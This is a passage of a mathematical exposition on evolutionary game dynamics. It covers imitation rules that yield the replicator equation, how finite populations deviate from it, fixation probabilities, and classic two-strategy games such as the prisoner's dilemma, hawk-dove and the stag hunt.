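For imitation to give the replicator equation, luck must also affect individuals independently. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, consider shocks that affect all users of a strategy at once, as a traffic jam delays everyone on the same road. These shocks do not average out, however large the population. If they are strong enough, a strategy can survive forever even if its expected payoff is always lower than another's. It dies out if the shocks are weak, or if people compare payoffs added up over time.

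The replicator equation depends more on people having little information than on any other premise. Schlag reports that when people see two others instead of one, there is no longer a rule that is best in every environment. If people fully know the game and what everyone is doing, the best rule is to switch immediately to the action with the highest expected payoff. In the bandit setting, the whole population then adopts the best action at once.

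### Rules that use only one of the two payoffs

Schlag's condition restricts only a difference between probabilities, so quite different imitation rules can satisfy it. Suppose a person who earned u sees someone who earned v and copies them with probability (v + g)/R, where g may depend on u and v but must stay the same when the roles are reversed. Subtracting the reverse probability, (u + g)/R, cancels g and leaves (v - u)/R. In proportional imitation, g is minus the smaller of the two payoffs.

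One such habit is to react only to dissatisfaction with one's own payoff. Let U be the highest possible payoff and L the lowest, so that R = U - L. A dissatisfied person picks a model at random, ignores what the model earned, and copies with probability (U - own payoff)/R. A B-user's average probability of copying is then (U - f_B)/R and an A-user's is (U - f_A)/R, so that

x' = x(1 - x)[(U - f_B) - (U - f_A)]/R = x(1 - x)D/R.

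Schlag shows that this is the only one of the best rules that does not use the observed person's payoff. He also cites an interpretation by the economists Binmore, Gale and Samuelson, in which each person draws an aspiration level at random between L and U and copies somebody whenever their own payoff is below it.

Under the opposite rule, an individual looks only at the model's payoff v and copies with probability (v - L)/R. L cancels because (f_A - L) - (f_B - L) = D, so the equation is the same. Mertikopoulos and Viossat use this "imitation of success" as their basic model. The table applies the rules to the example in which A yields 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, while B always yields 1.

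| Rule | B-user copies A-user | A-user copies B-user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy whoever did better | 0.400 | 0.600 | -0.200 |
| Proportional imitation | 0.267 | 0.200 | 0.067 |
| Dissatisfaction | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.067 |
| Imitation of success | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.067 |

People who imitate out of dissatisfaction switch about three times as often as proportional imitators when they meet a user of the other strategy, but the share of A rises equally fast under both rules. In a small population, the extra switching would make the share of A fluctuate more at random.

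### Rules that change only the speed

If people compare average payoffs, luck no longer affects who copies whom, and many more rules lead to the same outcome as the replicator equation. Users of the worse strategy only need to copy users of the better one more often than the reverse. The flow then has the sign of D, so the rest points, their stability and their basins stay the same. For example, copying whoever has the higher average payoff gives x' = x(1 - x) where D is positive and x' = -x(1 - x) where D is negative, so the speed of change doesn't depend on the size of the advantage.

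The Fermi rule, named after a function from physics, lies between this abrupt rule and a proportional one. The focal individual copies the model with probability

1/(1 + e^(-β(model's payoff - own payoff))).

The number β, which no longer stands for a payoff, measures how sensitive people are to the gap. The probability is one half when payoffs are equal and follows a smooth S-shaped curve towards 0 and 1 on either side. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, derive it by setting an individual's fitness to e^(β × payoff) and letting people copy with a probability equal to the model's share of the pair's total fitness. With average payoffs the flows are

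T_up = x(1 - x)/(1 + e^(-βD)) and T_down = x(1 - x)/(1 + e^(βD)),

and their difference is

x' = x(1 - x) tanh(βD/2).

The function tanh is zero at zero, has the same sign as its argument and lies between −1 and 1. For D = 0.4 and β = 1, tanh(βD/2) is 0.197, close to βD/2 = 0.2. For β = 10 it is 0.964, and people almost always copy whoever earns more. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) states that the Fermi rule does not give the standard equation in the limit of a large population, though for weak selection the rule has the same form as the local update rule.

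Claussen (2008), in *Discrete Stochastic Processes, Replicator and Fokker-Planck Equations of Coevolutionary Dynamics*, sets both rules beside the Moran process. In each step of that process one individual, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, has an identical offspring, which replaces a random member of the population. Let F = x f_A + (1 - x)f_B be the average fitness, which must be positive. The parent uses A with probability x f_A/F, and x rises only if the offspring replaces a B-user, which has probability 1 - x. Hence

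T_up = x(1 - x)f_A/F and T_down = x(1 - x)f_B/F,

and the limit is the adjusted replicator equation,

x' = x(1 - x)(f_A - f_B)/F.

Dividing by the average fitness F makes selection slower the higher F is. With f_A = 2, f_B = 1 and x = 0.3, F is 1.3 and x' is 0.162. Adding 10 to both fitnesses cuts x' to 0.019, while doubling both leaves it unchanged. Under the Fermi rule, as in the replicator equation, adding the same amount to both fitnesses has no effect. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) notes that for this reason the Fermi rule can be unaffected by some of a game's parameters.

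In the cooperation game of Traulsen and colleagues, defectors needed about 7.3 units of time to grow from 10 to 50 percent of the population under the local update rule. With the same numbers, they need about 4.3 under the adjusted equation. In simulations with 200 individuals, defectors also took over faster in the Moran process than under the local update rule. Maynard Smith, who introduced the adjusted equation, asked which version describes evolution better, and Traulsen and colleagues answer that it depends on how individuals replace or copy one another. For two strategies in one population, the choice of equation affects only the timing, but with two interacting populations it can change the outcome.

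### Rules that move the rest points

Timing is no longer all that changes when people apply a rule that is not proportional to the results of single games. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, studies people who copy anyone whose latest payoff was higher than theirs, a rule he calls "imitate the better realization". Let A earn 10 against A and 0 against B, and let B always earn 3. Then D = 10x - 3, and under the replicator equation A spreads once its share exceeds 0.3. But an A-user is ahead of a B-user only after meeting another A-user, which has probability x, so under Loginov's rule

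x' = x(1 - x)[x - (1 - x)] = x(1 - x)(2x - 1).

The threshold is now 0.5. At x = 0.4, A-users earn 4 on average and B-users earn 3, but A still dies out because most A-users have just earned nothing. Raising the payoff of 10 to 1,000 would lower the replicator threshold to 0.003 but leave Loginov's at 0.5, because people ignore how much better someone did.

At such a rest point, equal numbers of people switch in each direction, but payoffs need not be equal. Payoffs can also differ in a stable mixture. Suppose A earns 10 against B and 0 against A, while B still earns 3. The replicator equation leads to x = 0.7, where both strategies earn 3. Under Loginov's rule the population settles at x = 0.5, where A-users earn 5 on average and B-users earn 3.

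Loginov finds that two-strategy games have the same number of rest points, with the same stability, under his rule as under the replicator equation. But if the game has more than two different payoffs, an interior rest point under his rule can lie only at about 0.29, 0.38, 0.5, 0.62 or 0.71. If there are only two different payoffs, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, unequal payoffs always differ by the same amount, so his rule gives the replicator equation multiplied by a constant.

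The Fermi rule moves the rest points too if people apply it to single results. Each comparison then contributes tanh(β × gap/2), and in the game with payoffs of 10, 0 and 3 the threshold is where

x tanh(3.5β) = (1 - x) tanh(1.5β).

This gives x = 0.307 for β = 0.1, 0.403 for β = 0.5 and 0.476 for β = 1. The threshold rises from the replicator value of 0.3 towards Loginov's 0.5 as people become more sensitive to payoffs. Because tanh is curved, the Fermi rule violates Schlag's condition for every positive β. In the lottery with p = 0.4, it moves people towards the worse action when β exceeds about 1.3.

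Rules without imitation can reverse the result. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Mean Dynamics*, simulate 1,000 players in a game where two A-users earn 2 each, two B-users earn 1 each, and a mixed pair earns nothing. At the start 30 percent use A, just below the replicator threshold of 1/3, so A disappears under proportional imitation. In another version, players who revise try each strategy once against a random opponent and adopt the one that earned more, choosing at random after a tie. If x is the share of players using A, then A earns more with probability x, and the trials tie at zero with probability x(1 - x). The inflow to A is therefore x + x(1 - x)/2 and the outflow is x, which gives x' = x(1 - x)/2, so A takes over from any positive share.

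### Strategies that nobody uses

Copying alone cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses, so x = 0 and x = 1 are rest points even when they are not Nash equilibria (states where nobody could gain by switching). For example, when everyone in the sharing game grabs, everyone earns nothing, though a single sharer would earn 1.

Mutation removes this limitation. Suppose that a person who revises picks one of the two strategies at random with probability μ and otherwise imitates as before. In the notation used here, the formula of Izquierdo and colleagues for such noise becomes

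x' = (1 - μ)x(1 - x)D/R + μ(1/2 - x).

At x = 0 this equals μ/2, so sharers appear among the grabbers and then spread because they earn more. Mutation also preserves a strategy that would otherwise vanish. With a constant D of -0.1, R = 1 and μ = 0.001, the stable rest point moves from 0 to about 0.005, where random choice adds A-users as fast as imitation removes them.

Traulsen and colleagues show that spontaneous mutation enters as a separate term of this kind whatever process it accompanies. Mistakes made while copying work differently. Hauert and McAvoy give formulas for the case where mutants arise only when an individual reproduces. The fitter strategy has more offspring and so produces more mutants, which means the effect of mutation depends on f_A and f_B as well as on x.

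## How well the equation describes a finite population

In a population of M people, the share playing each strategy changes in random jumps of 1/M, so the replicator equation describes it only approximately. The approximation's accuracy depends mostly on M and on the length of time considered.

### Close to the path for a fixed time

The basic guarantee comes from Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*. They consider any rule under which one random individual may switch every 1/M of a unit of time, with probabilities that depend only on x and vary smoothly enough with it. Let the population and the equation start from the same x, and follow both until time T. If M is large enough, the probability that they ever differ by ε or more during that time is at most

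2e^(-cε²M).

The constant c is positive and does not depend on M, so the risk of a deviation of any given size falls exponentially as the population grows. However, c does depend on T. Their proof gives c = e^(-2LT)/(8KT), where L is the steepest slope of the equation's right-hand side and K depends on the right-hand side's greatest absolute value.

In the game where a player earns 1 for meeting the other strategy and 0 for meeting the same one, if people follow the local update rule at full strength (w = 1), then L = 1 and K is about 2.4. To be 99 percent sure that x stays within 0.1 of the path, the bound requires about 75,000 people for one unit of time and about 5 × 10^13 for ten. These numbers are so large because the proof allows every early deviation to grow at the fastest rate the equation permits anywhere, whereas deviations near a stable rest point shrink. The noise calculation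 below implies that the typical deviation in this game is about 0.016 among 1,000 people.

If the population starts in the basin of an attractor, away from the basin's edge, there is a region inside the basin that it leaves before time t with probability at most 2(t + 1)e^(-γM), where M is the population size and γ is positive and does not depend on M or t. The time it stays there therefore grows at least exponentially with M, and a large population spends almost all of that time close to the attractor. Benaïm and Weibull add that their results also hold if people revise their strategies at random moments instead of at fixed intervals.

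### In the end one strategy disappears

Neither result covers infinite time. Under most imitation rules, a mixed population always has some small chance of a run of switches that wipes out one strategy for good, and given unlimited time, such a run eventually occurs. Benaïm and Weibull state that a finite population reaches x = 0 or x = 1 with probability one and stays there if users of every strategy have some chance of abandoning it while the population is mixed, and nobody can take up an absent strategy.

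The long-run prediction depends on whether time or population size goes to infinity first. If the 0/1 game starts at x = 0.5 and M goes to infinity first, x stays at 0.5 forever. If time goes to infinity first, x ends at 0 or 1, each with probability one half, however large M is. Benaïm and Weibull consider the second prediction of little practical relevance for large populations, since x may take an enormously long time to reach 0 or 1.

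Mutation changes the long run, because lost strategies can return. In their 2006 paper, Traulsen and colleagues calculate how often a population under the Moran process with mutation visits each value of x. Without selection, the population is mostly near x = 0 or x = 1 if the mutation rate is below 1/(2 + M), and mostly near an even mixture if it is above. Population size still matters with selection. In their example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.25 and raises the other player's by 1, with w = 0.2 and a mutation rate of 0.01. A population of 50 most often consists entirely of defectors, while a population of 10,000 most often has about 14 percent cooperators, which is the stable rest point of the equation with mutation.

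When there are two attractors, mutation can remove the influence of the population's starting point. Benaïm and Weibull show that if one attractor is harder to leave than to reach, a large population spends almost all its time near that attractor in the long run.

### The correction: drift plus noise

Over a fixed time the first correction to the equation is easy to derive. The derivation of the equation used only the mean change of x in one step, (T_up - T_down)/M. The mean squared change is (T_up + T_down)/M², because a rise and a fall both count as positive. Over the M steps in a unit of time, the random part of the movement therefore has a variance of (T_up + T_down)/M. (Strictly, one should subtract the square of the mean change. At x = 0.3 in the 0/1 game that lowers T_up + T_down from 0.21 to 0.203, and at a rest point it subtracts nothing.)

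Under the local update rule the payoff terms in T_up and T_down cancel when added, and the sum is x(1 - x). The population therefore follows

x' = w x(1 - x)D/Δ + √(x(1 - x)/M) × ξ,

where ξ stands for random shocks that are independent from moment to moment and have variance 1 per unit of time. The noise does not depend on payoffs at all. It vanishes at x = 0 and x = 1, so a lost strategy stays lost.

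In the 0/1 game with w = 1, the drift is x(1 - x)(1 - 2x), so small deviations from x = 0.5 shrink at rate 0.5. The drift reduces the variance of x at twice that rate, or 1, while noise adds 1/(4M) per unit of time. The two effects balance when the variance is 1/(4M). The standard deviation is then 1/(2√M), or 0.05 for 100 people and 0.005 for 10,000. The spread would be the same if everyone chose a strategy by tossing a coin.

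Weaker selection pulls the population less strongly toward an even split, while the noise stays the same, so the variance becomes 1/(4wM). With w = 0.1 and M = 100, the standard deviation is about 0.16, and the population is often far from an even split.

Near an unstable rest point, random fluctuations can determine which way the population goes. In a population of 100, a messaging service with a threshold of 0.3 that starts with 31 users fails almost as often as it succeeds. In a population of a million, a service that starts with the same 31 percent is 10,000 users above the threshold and almost never fails.

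In their 2005 paper, Traulsen and colleagues tested the approximation in the cooperation game with b = 1, c = 0.5 and w = 0.9. They started populations with 10 percent defectors and recorded the share of defectors at the moment when the equation predicts 50 percent. Averaged over a million runs, the deviation from 50 percent shrank in proportion to 1/M as the population size M grew. The variance between runs also shrank in proportion to 1/M, so the typical deviation in a single run shrinks only as 1/√M. A simulation with 200 individuals followed the equation's curve closely, and the equation with noise matched the simulations.

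Noise causes part of the gap in the average. Defectors in this game grow at a rate proportional to x(1 - x), and the average of x(1 - x) over many runs is lower than its value at the average x by exactly the variance of x. The average share of defectors therefore lags slightly behind the equation.

### Same equation, different noise

Rules that lead to the same equation can differ widely in their noise. Under proportional imitation with average payoffs, all switching goes in one direction, and T_up + T_down is x(1 - x)|D|/Δ. When payoffs are equal, no one switches. In the 0/1 game, a population of 100 reaches 50 A-users and stays there, while a population of 101 alternates forever between 50 and 51. Neither population ever loses a strategy, because users of the better strategy never abandon it, which violates the first of Benaïm and Weibull's conditions.

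If people compare the results of single games instead, switching continues at x = 0.5 because an A-user and a B-user each have a 25 percent chance of being ahead. The noise variance is 0.125/M, half that of the local update rule, so the standard deviation for 100 people is 0.035.

In the limit of infinitely strong selection, the Fermi rule also loses its noise, and people always copy whoever has the higher average payoff. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) shows that, in a game that favours a mixture, the population is then trapped around the interior rest point.

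### Selection that weakens as the population grows

The variance 1/(4wM) suggests that the equation can remain accurate even when selection is very weak, provided w × M is large. Morandotti and Orlando (2025), in *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process*, prove a theorem of this kind for any number of strategies. In their process, an individual's fitness is 1 - w + w × (average payoff), where payoffs are non-negative. They let w tend to zero while M tends to infinity.

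Let τ be the length of one step. Selection changes x by an amount of order w/M per step, or w/(Mτ) per unit of time. The noise has a variance of order 1/M² per step, or 1/(M²τ) per unit of time. To get the replicator equation as τ goes to 0, the first rate must stay constant and the second must vanish. Morandotti and Orlando achieve this by letting M grow as τ^(-p) and w shrink as τ^q, with p and q positive, p + q = 1 and p greater than 1/2. This means w must fall more slowly than 1/M as the population grows.

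For instance, w = 1/√M meets the condition. With 10,000 individuals, w is 0.01 and one unit of time contains a million steps, or a hundred per individual. If p + q exceeds 1, selection is too slow to change the population in the limit. If the sum is below 1, time must be measured on a different scale. At p = 1/2, the noise remains in the limit.

Under these assumptions, the distribution of the population's state converges to the one the replicator equation predicts, at every moment of a finite time interval. With fixed w, the Moran process leads to the adjusted equation, which divides by average fitness. Here average fitness tends to 1 as w vanishes, so the limit is the standard equation. The proof gives no error bound for a given M, so it is less informative about any particular population than Benaïm and Weibull's result.

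### How long both strategies last

Without selection only noise remains, and one can calculate how long a mixture survives. Let t(x) be the mean time until one strategy is lost. Since x has no drift, t changes on average only through its curvature, and it must fall by one unit per unit of time:

(1/2) × (x(1 - x)/M) × t''(x) = -1, with t(0) = t(1) = 0.

The solution is t(x) = -2M[x ln x + (1 - x) ln(1 - x)]. Starting from x = 0.5, the mean time is 2M ln 2, which is about 139 time units for M = 100 people and 13,900 for M = 10,000.

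A strategy that starts with one user usually vanishes or takes over in much less time. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2008) gives exact results for a process that is identical to the local update rule when there is no selection. In that case, if one of 100 individuals uses A, the strategy vanishes or takes over after 10.4 time units on average. In the rare cases where A takes over, the average is 198 units.

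Selection towards a mixture greatly prolongs coexistence. In the 0/1 game under the local update rule with w = 1, a population of ten that starts evenly split keeps both strategies for about 650 time units on average, compared with about 14 without selection. For 100 people, the mean exceeds 10^28 time units. A point attractor of the equation can therefore describe a finite population for a very long time, even though the population must eventually leave it.

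Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculate how long a successful newcomer's strategy takes to take over a population of size M under the Moran process. In the units used here, this time grows as ln M if one strategy always does better or if both pure states are stable, as M without selection, and exponentially with M if selection favours a mixture. They also prove that, in every two-strategy game, a single A-user who succeeds among B-users takes the same time, on average, as a single B-user who succeeds among A-users, although the two chances of success can be very different.

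### The chance that one newcomer takes over

Let φ_i be the probability that A eventually takes over when i individuals use it, which biologists call the fixation probability. One step leads from i to i + 1, to i - 1 or nowhere, and φ_i must equal the average of φ after the step. Rearranged, this says

φ_(i+1) - φ_i = r_i (φ_i - φ_(i-1)), where r_i = T_down/T_up when i individuals use A.

Since φ_0 = 0, the first difference is φ_1, the second r_1 φ_1, the third r_1 r_2 φ_1, and so on. All M differences add up to φ_M = 1, so a single newcomer takes over with probability

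φ_1 = 1/(1 + r_1 + r_1 r_2 + ... + r_1 r_2 ... r_(M-1)).

Without selection, every r_i is 1 and φ_1 = 1/M. Suppose instead that A has a constant advantage equal to a tenth of the largest payoff gap. Under the local update rule with w = 1, each r_i is then 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and φ_1 is about 0.18 in any large population. A single A player therefore fails to take over about 82 percent of the time, although under the equation A spreads from every positive share. Under proportional imitation with average payoffs, which leads to the same equation, r_i is zero and a single A player always takes over.

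This does not contradict Benaïm and Weibull's theorem, which concerns a fixed time T. In the equation, A takes 69 units of time to reach one half when it starts with one user in 1,000, and about 138 when it starts with one in a million. As M grows, the equation's solution starting from a single user also stays near x = 0 for longer than any fixed T.

The theorem's exponential improvement appears if A starts with a fixed share of the population, such as 1 percent. If A starts with i users, it fails with a probability of about 0.82^i. With 100 people there is one initial user, and A fails 82 percent of the time. With 1,000 people there are ten, and A fails 13 percent of the time. With 10,000 people there are 100, and the probability that A fails is about 2 in a billion.

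### Taking over without being able to invade

In the equation, a strategy that does worse than its rival while rare dies out. In a finite population it may reach the threshold by luck, after which selection carries it the rest of the way. Suppose the messaging service has a threshold of 0.2, so that D = x - 0.2, and people follow the Fermi rule with β = 1. Then r_i = e^(-D), and the formula gives:

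| Population | Chance that one user's service takes over | Chance without selection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.1 percent | 5 percent |
| 200 | 0.057 percent | 0.5 percent |

Among 20 people, the first user is at a disadvantage, but three more users are enough to reach the threshold, and selection on the whole helps the service take over. Among 200 people, 39 more are needed, and selection reduces the chance of a takeover to about a ninth of what pure luck would give. Antal and Scheuring discuss a similar case from work by Martin Nowak and colleagues. In the equation, Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move, cannot spread among constant defectors. In populations of intermediate size, however, a single Tit-for-Tat player's chance of taking over can be four or five times the neutral probability 1/M.

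When selection is weak enough, the formula of Altrock and Traulsen implies that selection raises a newcomer's chance of taking over above 1/M if the threshold lies below about 1/3. Selection at low shares affects this chance more than selection at high shares, because every attempt passes through the low shares and few get further.

Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, show that such cases can occur no matter how large the population is. They study groups whose members each contribute to a common good, and mutants who contribute slightly more or less than everybody else. For any population size M, they construct smooth benefit and cost functions with which a lone mutant does worse than the residents but two or more mutants do better, and the mutant's chance of taking over exceeds 1/M. In an infinite population,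 the resident contribution in the same game is evolutionarily stable. They confirmed the finite-population result in simulations with 200 individuals in groups of five, using ten million runs for each mutant strategy.

They choose the game in their construction to fit M. When the game is fixed and M grows, they find that the result depends on the benefits and costs. Under one condition on these, selection in a sufficiently large population opposes takeover by any similar mutant, whatever process turns fitness into changes of x. If the opposite condition holds, selection favours takeover under some processes and opposes it under others, however large the population is.

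The equation gives no reliable answer here because these mutants are almost identical to the residents. The gap in fitness shrinks with the square of the difference in contributions, and noise dominates selection unless M is much larger than the inverse of that gap. For any M, some mutants are too similar to the residents to meet this condition. Selection "favours" their takeover only in the sense that its probability is above 1/M, and for nearly identical mutants it is barely above.

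## Linear fitness: dominance, coexistence and two stable outcomes

Whether a strategy spreads depends on the sign of its advantage, D(x), so the outcome turns on how D varies with x. The simplest source of such variation is a game between two people who meet by chance. A payoff matrix lists what each strategy earns against each possible opponent:

| | Opponent uses A | Opponent uses B |
|---|---|---|
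| A-user earns | a | b |
| B-user earns | c | d |

With random pairing in a large population, f_A = ax + b(1 - x), as before, and f_B = cx + d(1 - x), so that

D(x) = (a - c)x + (b - d)(1 - x).

Both fitnesses and the advantage are straight lines in x, which need not be so in larger groups.

### Two signs decide the outcome

The difference a - c is A's advantage against an opponent who uses A, and b - d is its advantage against an opponent who uses B. D(x) is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of opponent is. It runs from b - d at x = 0 to a - c at x = 1. If the two differences have the same sign, so does every average of them, and D never reaches zero between the ends. If their signs differ, D crosses zero exactly once, at

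x* = (b - d)/((b - d) - (a - c)).

So a game between random pairs has at most one interior rest point, unless both differences are zero and every x is a rest point. At x* the right-hand side of the replicator equation has slope

(a - c)(b - d)/((b - d) - (a - c)).

The numerator is negative when the signs differ, so the rest point is stable if b - d is positive (A does better while it is rare) and unstable if b - d is negative.

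| a - c | b - d | Movement from x = 0 (left) to x = 1 (right) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | ○ → → → → ● | A dominates |
| negative | negative | ● ← ← ← ← ○ | B dominates |
| negative | positive | ○ → → ● ← ← ○ | coexistence |
| positive | negative | ● ← ← ○ → → ● | two stable pure states |
| zero | zero | no movement | neutrality |

Traulsen and Hauert (2008) use the same classification in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* and call the case of two stable pure states "bistability." The sharing game from earlier is an example of coexistence, and the messaging service has two stable states.

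Many matrices lead to the same equation because only the two differences matter. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) therefore subtracts a from the first column and d from the second, which leaves only two numbers to consider.

If only one of the differences a - c and b - d is zero, the sign of the other determines which strategy takes over. With a = c and b > d, the advantage of A is (b - d)(1 - x). This is positive at every x below 1, so A takes over, although its advantage shrinks to zero as x approaches 1. *Density games* derives the same conditions, including those for ties, in a model that also tracks population size, provided that both strategies have the same growth rate.

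### Dominance: the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players either cooperates (A) or defects (B). Take a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors only 1 each, but a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. The differences are -2 and -1, so defection pays more whatever the other player does. Then D(x) = -2x - (1 - x) = -(1 + x), and

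x' = -x(1 - x)(1 + x).

The share of cooperators, x, declines from every mixed state according to x' = -x(1 - x²). Multiplying both sides by 2x gives (x²)' = -2x²(1 - x²), so x² follows the same S-curve as the share of a strategy with a constant fitness disadvantage of 2. If 99 percent of the population cooperates at the start, half still cooperates after 2.5 units of time, and 1 percent after about 6.6.

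The average fitness of the population is

F = x × 3x + (1 - x)(5x + 1 - x) = 1 + 3x - x².

The mean fitness F falls steadily from 3 to 1 as x goes from 1 to 0, although the strategy that spreads is always the fitter one. At x = 0.5, for example, cooperators earn 1.5 and defectors 3, and x' is -0.375. The shift to the fitter strategy raises F at a rate of 0.375 × 1.5, or about 0.56. But everybody also meets fewer cooperators as x falls. Per unit of x lost, a cooperator's fitness falls by 3 and a defector's by 4, an average of 3.5, which lowers F at a rate of 0.375 × 3.5, or about 1.31. F therefore falls at a net rate of 0.75.

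The geneticist Ronald Fisher had separated these two effects decades earlier. His "fundamental theorem" of natural selection concerns only the first, which in this setting equals x(1 - x)D² and is never negative. He ascribed the second to a deterioration of the environment, which includes an organism's competitors and so changes as they evolve. According to *The purpose of adaptation*, George Price, Maynard Smith's co-author, established that the theorem is correct when read this way, but admitted he was disappointed that it does not establish more. *The stagnation paradox* reports that researchers in different fields have independently rediscovered why fitness stagnates, some of them unaware of the earlier work.

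Average fitness is also a poor guide to the dynamics because changing the payoffs can change F without affecting how x evolves. Adding 3 to both payoffs against a defector, so that b = 3 and d = 4, leaves the equation for x the same, but F now rises from 3 to 4 as defection spreads, and there is no longer any dilemma. Selection always raises average fitness only in special games, such as those with b = c, where two people who meet always earn the same as each other. The slope of F is then 2D, so F changes at the rate 2x(1 - x)D², which is never negative.

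All this assumes that the two types differ only in what they earn from the game. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, consider this unlikely in general. If cooperators had an additional advantage of 1.5 regardless of whom they met, D would become 0.5 - x, and half the population would cooperate in the long run, although the game itself would be unchanged. Tarnita and Traulsen study the harder case, in which interactions depend on the numbers of each type and the population cannot grow without limit. In that case, no equation for x alone exists if the types' own growth rates differ.

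### Coexistence: hawk-dove

Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. According to Tarnita and Traulsen, the usual explanation had been that total war would be bad for the species. In the hawk-dove game, two animals contest a resource worth V. A hawk fights and a dove backs down. Two hawks fight until one is seriously hurt, which lowers its payoff by C. Each wins half the time, so each earns (V - C)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource and leaves the dove with nothing. Two doves split it.

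Let A be hawk, V = 2 and C = 6. Then a = -2, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 1. Hawks do worse than doves against hawks and better than doves against doves, and

D(x) = -2x + (1 - x) = 1 - 3x.

The population settles at x* = 1/3 from any mixed start. The slope there is -2/3, so a small deviation halves in about one unit of time. For any V and C with C greater than V, the equilibrium share of hawks is V/C, so hawks become rarer as fights do more damage.

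Selection between individuals is thus enough to limit conflict, but not as much as would be best for the species. At x = 1/3, hawks and doves both earn 2/3, whereas everyone would earn 1 in a population of only doves. That population is unstable because a rare hawk would earn 2.

### Two stable outcomes: the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, A means hunting a stag, which takes two people, and B means hunting hares, which anyone can do alone. Two stag hunters earn 4 each, a stag hunter whose partner goes after hares earns nothing, and a hare hunter always earns 3. With a = 4, b = 0 and c = d = 3,

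D(x) = x - 3(1 - x) = 4x - 3.

The interior rest point is at 3/4, where the slope is +3/4, so it is an unstable threshold. A population with 76 percent stag hunters ends up hunting stags, and one with 74 percent ends up hunting hares.

As with the messaging service, the outcome depends on the starting state, which the equation takes as given. Game theorists have two criteria for choosing between the outcomes. One is the higher payoff, which favours stag hunting because everyone earns more when all hunt stags than when all hunt hares. The other is risk dominance, which favours the safer strategy. Here that is hare hunting, which earns 3 on average against an opponent equally likely to do either, while stag hunting earns 2. Traulsen and Hauert define the risk-dominant strategy as the one with the larger basin of attraction, which is equivalent in a two-strategy game. A is risk dominant if a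 + b > c + d, or equivalently if x* is below 1/2. John Harsanyi, who introduced both criteria into economics with Reinhard Selten, at first held that rational players would choose the equilibrium with the higher payoff, but later changed his mind in favour of risk dominance.

If every starting share were equally likely, the population would end up hunting hares three times out of four. But the equation doesn't make them equally likely, and a group that already has a tradition of hunting stags will keep it.

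Benaïm and Weibull's result on mutation implies that chance can move a finite population out of the outcome its starting state led to. Leaving the stag outcome requires a quarter of the population to switch, compared with three quarters for the hare outcome. Under the local update rule with rare mutations, a large population should therefore spend almost all of its time hunting hares, though the first move between outcomes may take an extremely long time.

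### When the interior rest point reaches an end

Because a straight line has no bends, an interior rest point can normally disappear only by moving to x = 0 or x = 1. In hawk-dove this happens when fighting becomes less dangerous. Keep V at 2 and lower C, so that D(x) = 1 - Cx/2 and x* = 2/C:

| C | x* | Slope at x* | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | -0.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 1 |
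| 2.5 | 0.8 | -0.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.25 | -0.2 |

As C falls to V, the mixture x* reaches x = 1. When C is below V, x* is greater than 1, so it is no longer a possible share, though it is still a rest point of the equation. x* has become unstable and x = 1 has become stable. A transcritical bifurcation is a change like this one, in which two rest points meet and exchange stability.

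Near the bifurcation the population changes slowly. At C = 2 exactly, x' = x(1 - x)², and the doves decline more and more slowly as they become rarer. Reducing their share from 10 to 1 percent takes about 92 units of time, compared with about 10 at C = 1.6. At C = 1.6 the game is also a prisoner's dilemma in which playing hawk is defecting. Hawks earn more than doves against either opponent, yet everyone earns 0.2 in a population of hawks and would earn 1 in a population of doves.

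The final state changes gradually here, from 80 percent hawks at C = 2.5 to 100 percent at C = 2. In the stag hunt, the same bifurcation causes a more abrupt change, as it did for the messaging service. The threshold is a quarter of the value of hares, so it reaches 1 when that value rises from 3 to 4. The unstable rest point then meets x = 1, and stag hunting loses its stability with no stable mixture nearby to replace it.

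### Nash equilibria and evolutionarily stable states

*On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) defines a population state as a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use earns the highest payoff available in that state. A mixed state is therefore a Nash equilibrium if D = 0, the state x = 1 is one if a ≥ c, and the state x = 0 is one if d ≥ b. All Nash equilibria are rest points of the replicator equation, but across the three games, some rest points are not Nash equilibria and some Nash equilibria are not stable.

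| Game | Rest point | Nash equilibrium? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 (all defect) | yes | yes |
| | 1 (all cooperate) | no | no |
| Hawk-dove, C = 6 | 0 (all doves) | no | no |
| | 1/3 | yes | yes |
| | 1 (all hawks) | no | no |
| Stag hunt | 0 (all hunt hares) | yes | yes |
| | 3/4 | yes | no |
| | 1 (all hunt stags) | yes | yes |

Evolutionary stability is a stricter requirement, which Taylor and Jonker define for population states. Suppose a share p of the population uses A, and a small fraction ε of the population switches to a different mix, in which a share y uses A. State p is evolutionarily stable if, for every y other than p, the deviating group earns less on average than the rest when ε is small enough.

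With two strategies, as they observed, this amounts to stability under the replicator equation. To prove it, start from the state of the disturbed population,

x = p + ε(y - p),

which lies on the same side of p as y. In that state the rest of the population earns pf_A + (1 - p)f_B on average, and the deviating group earns yf_A + (1 - y)f_B. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(p - y)D(x).

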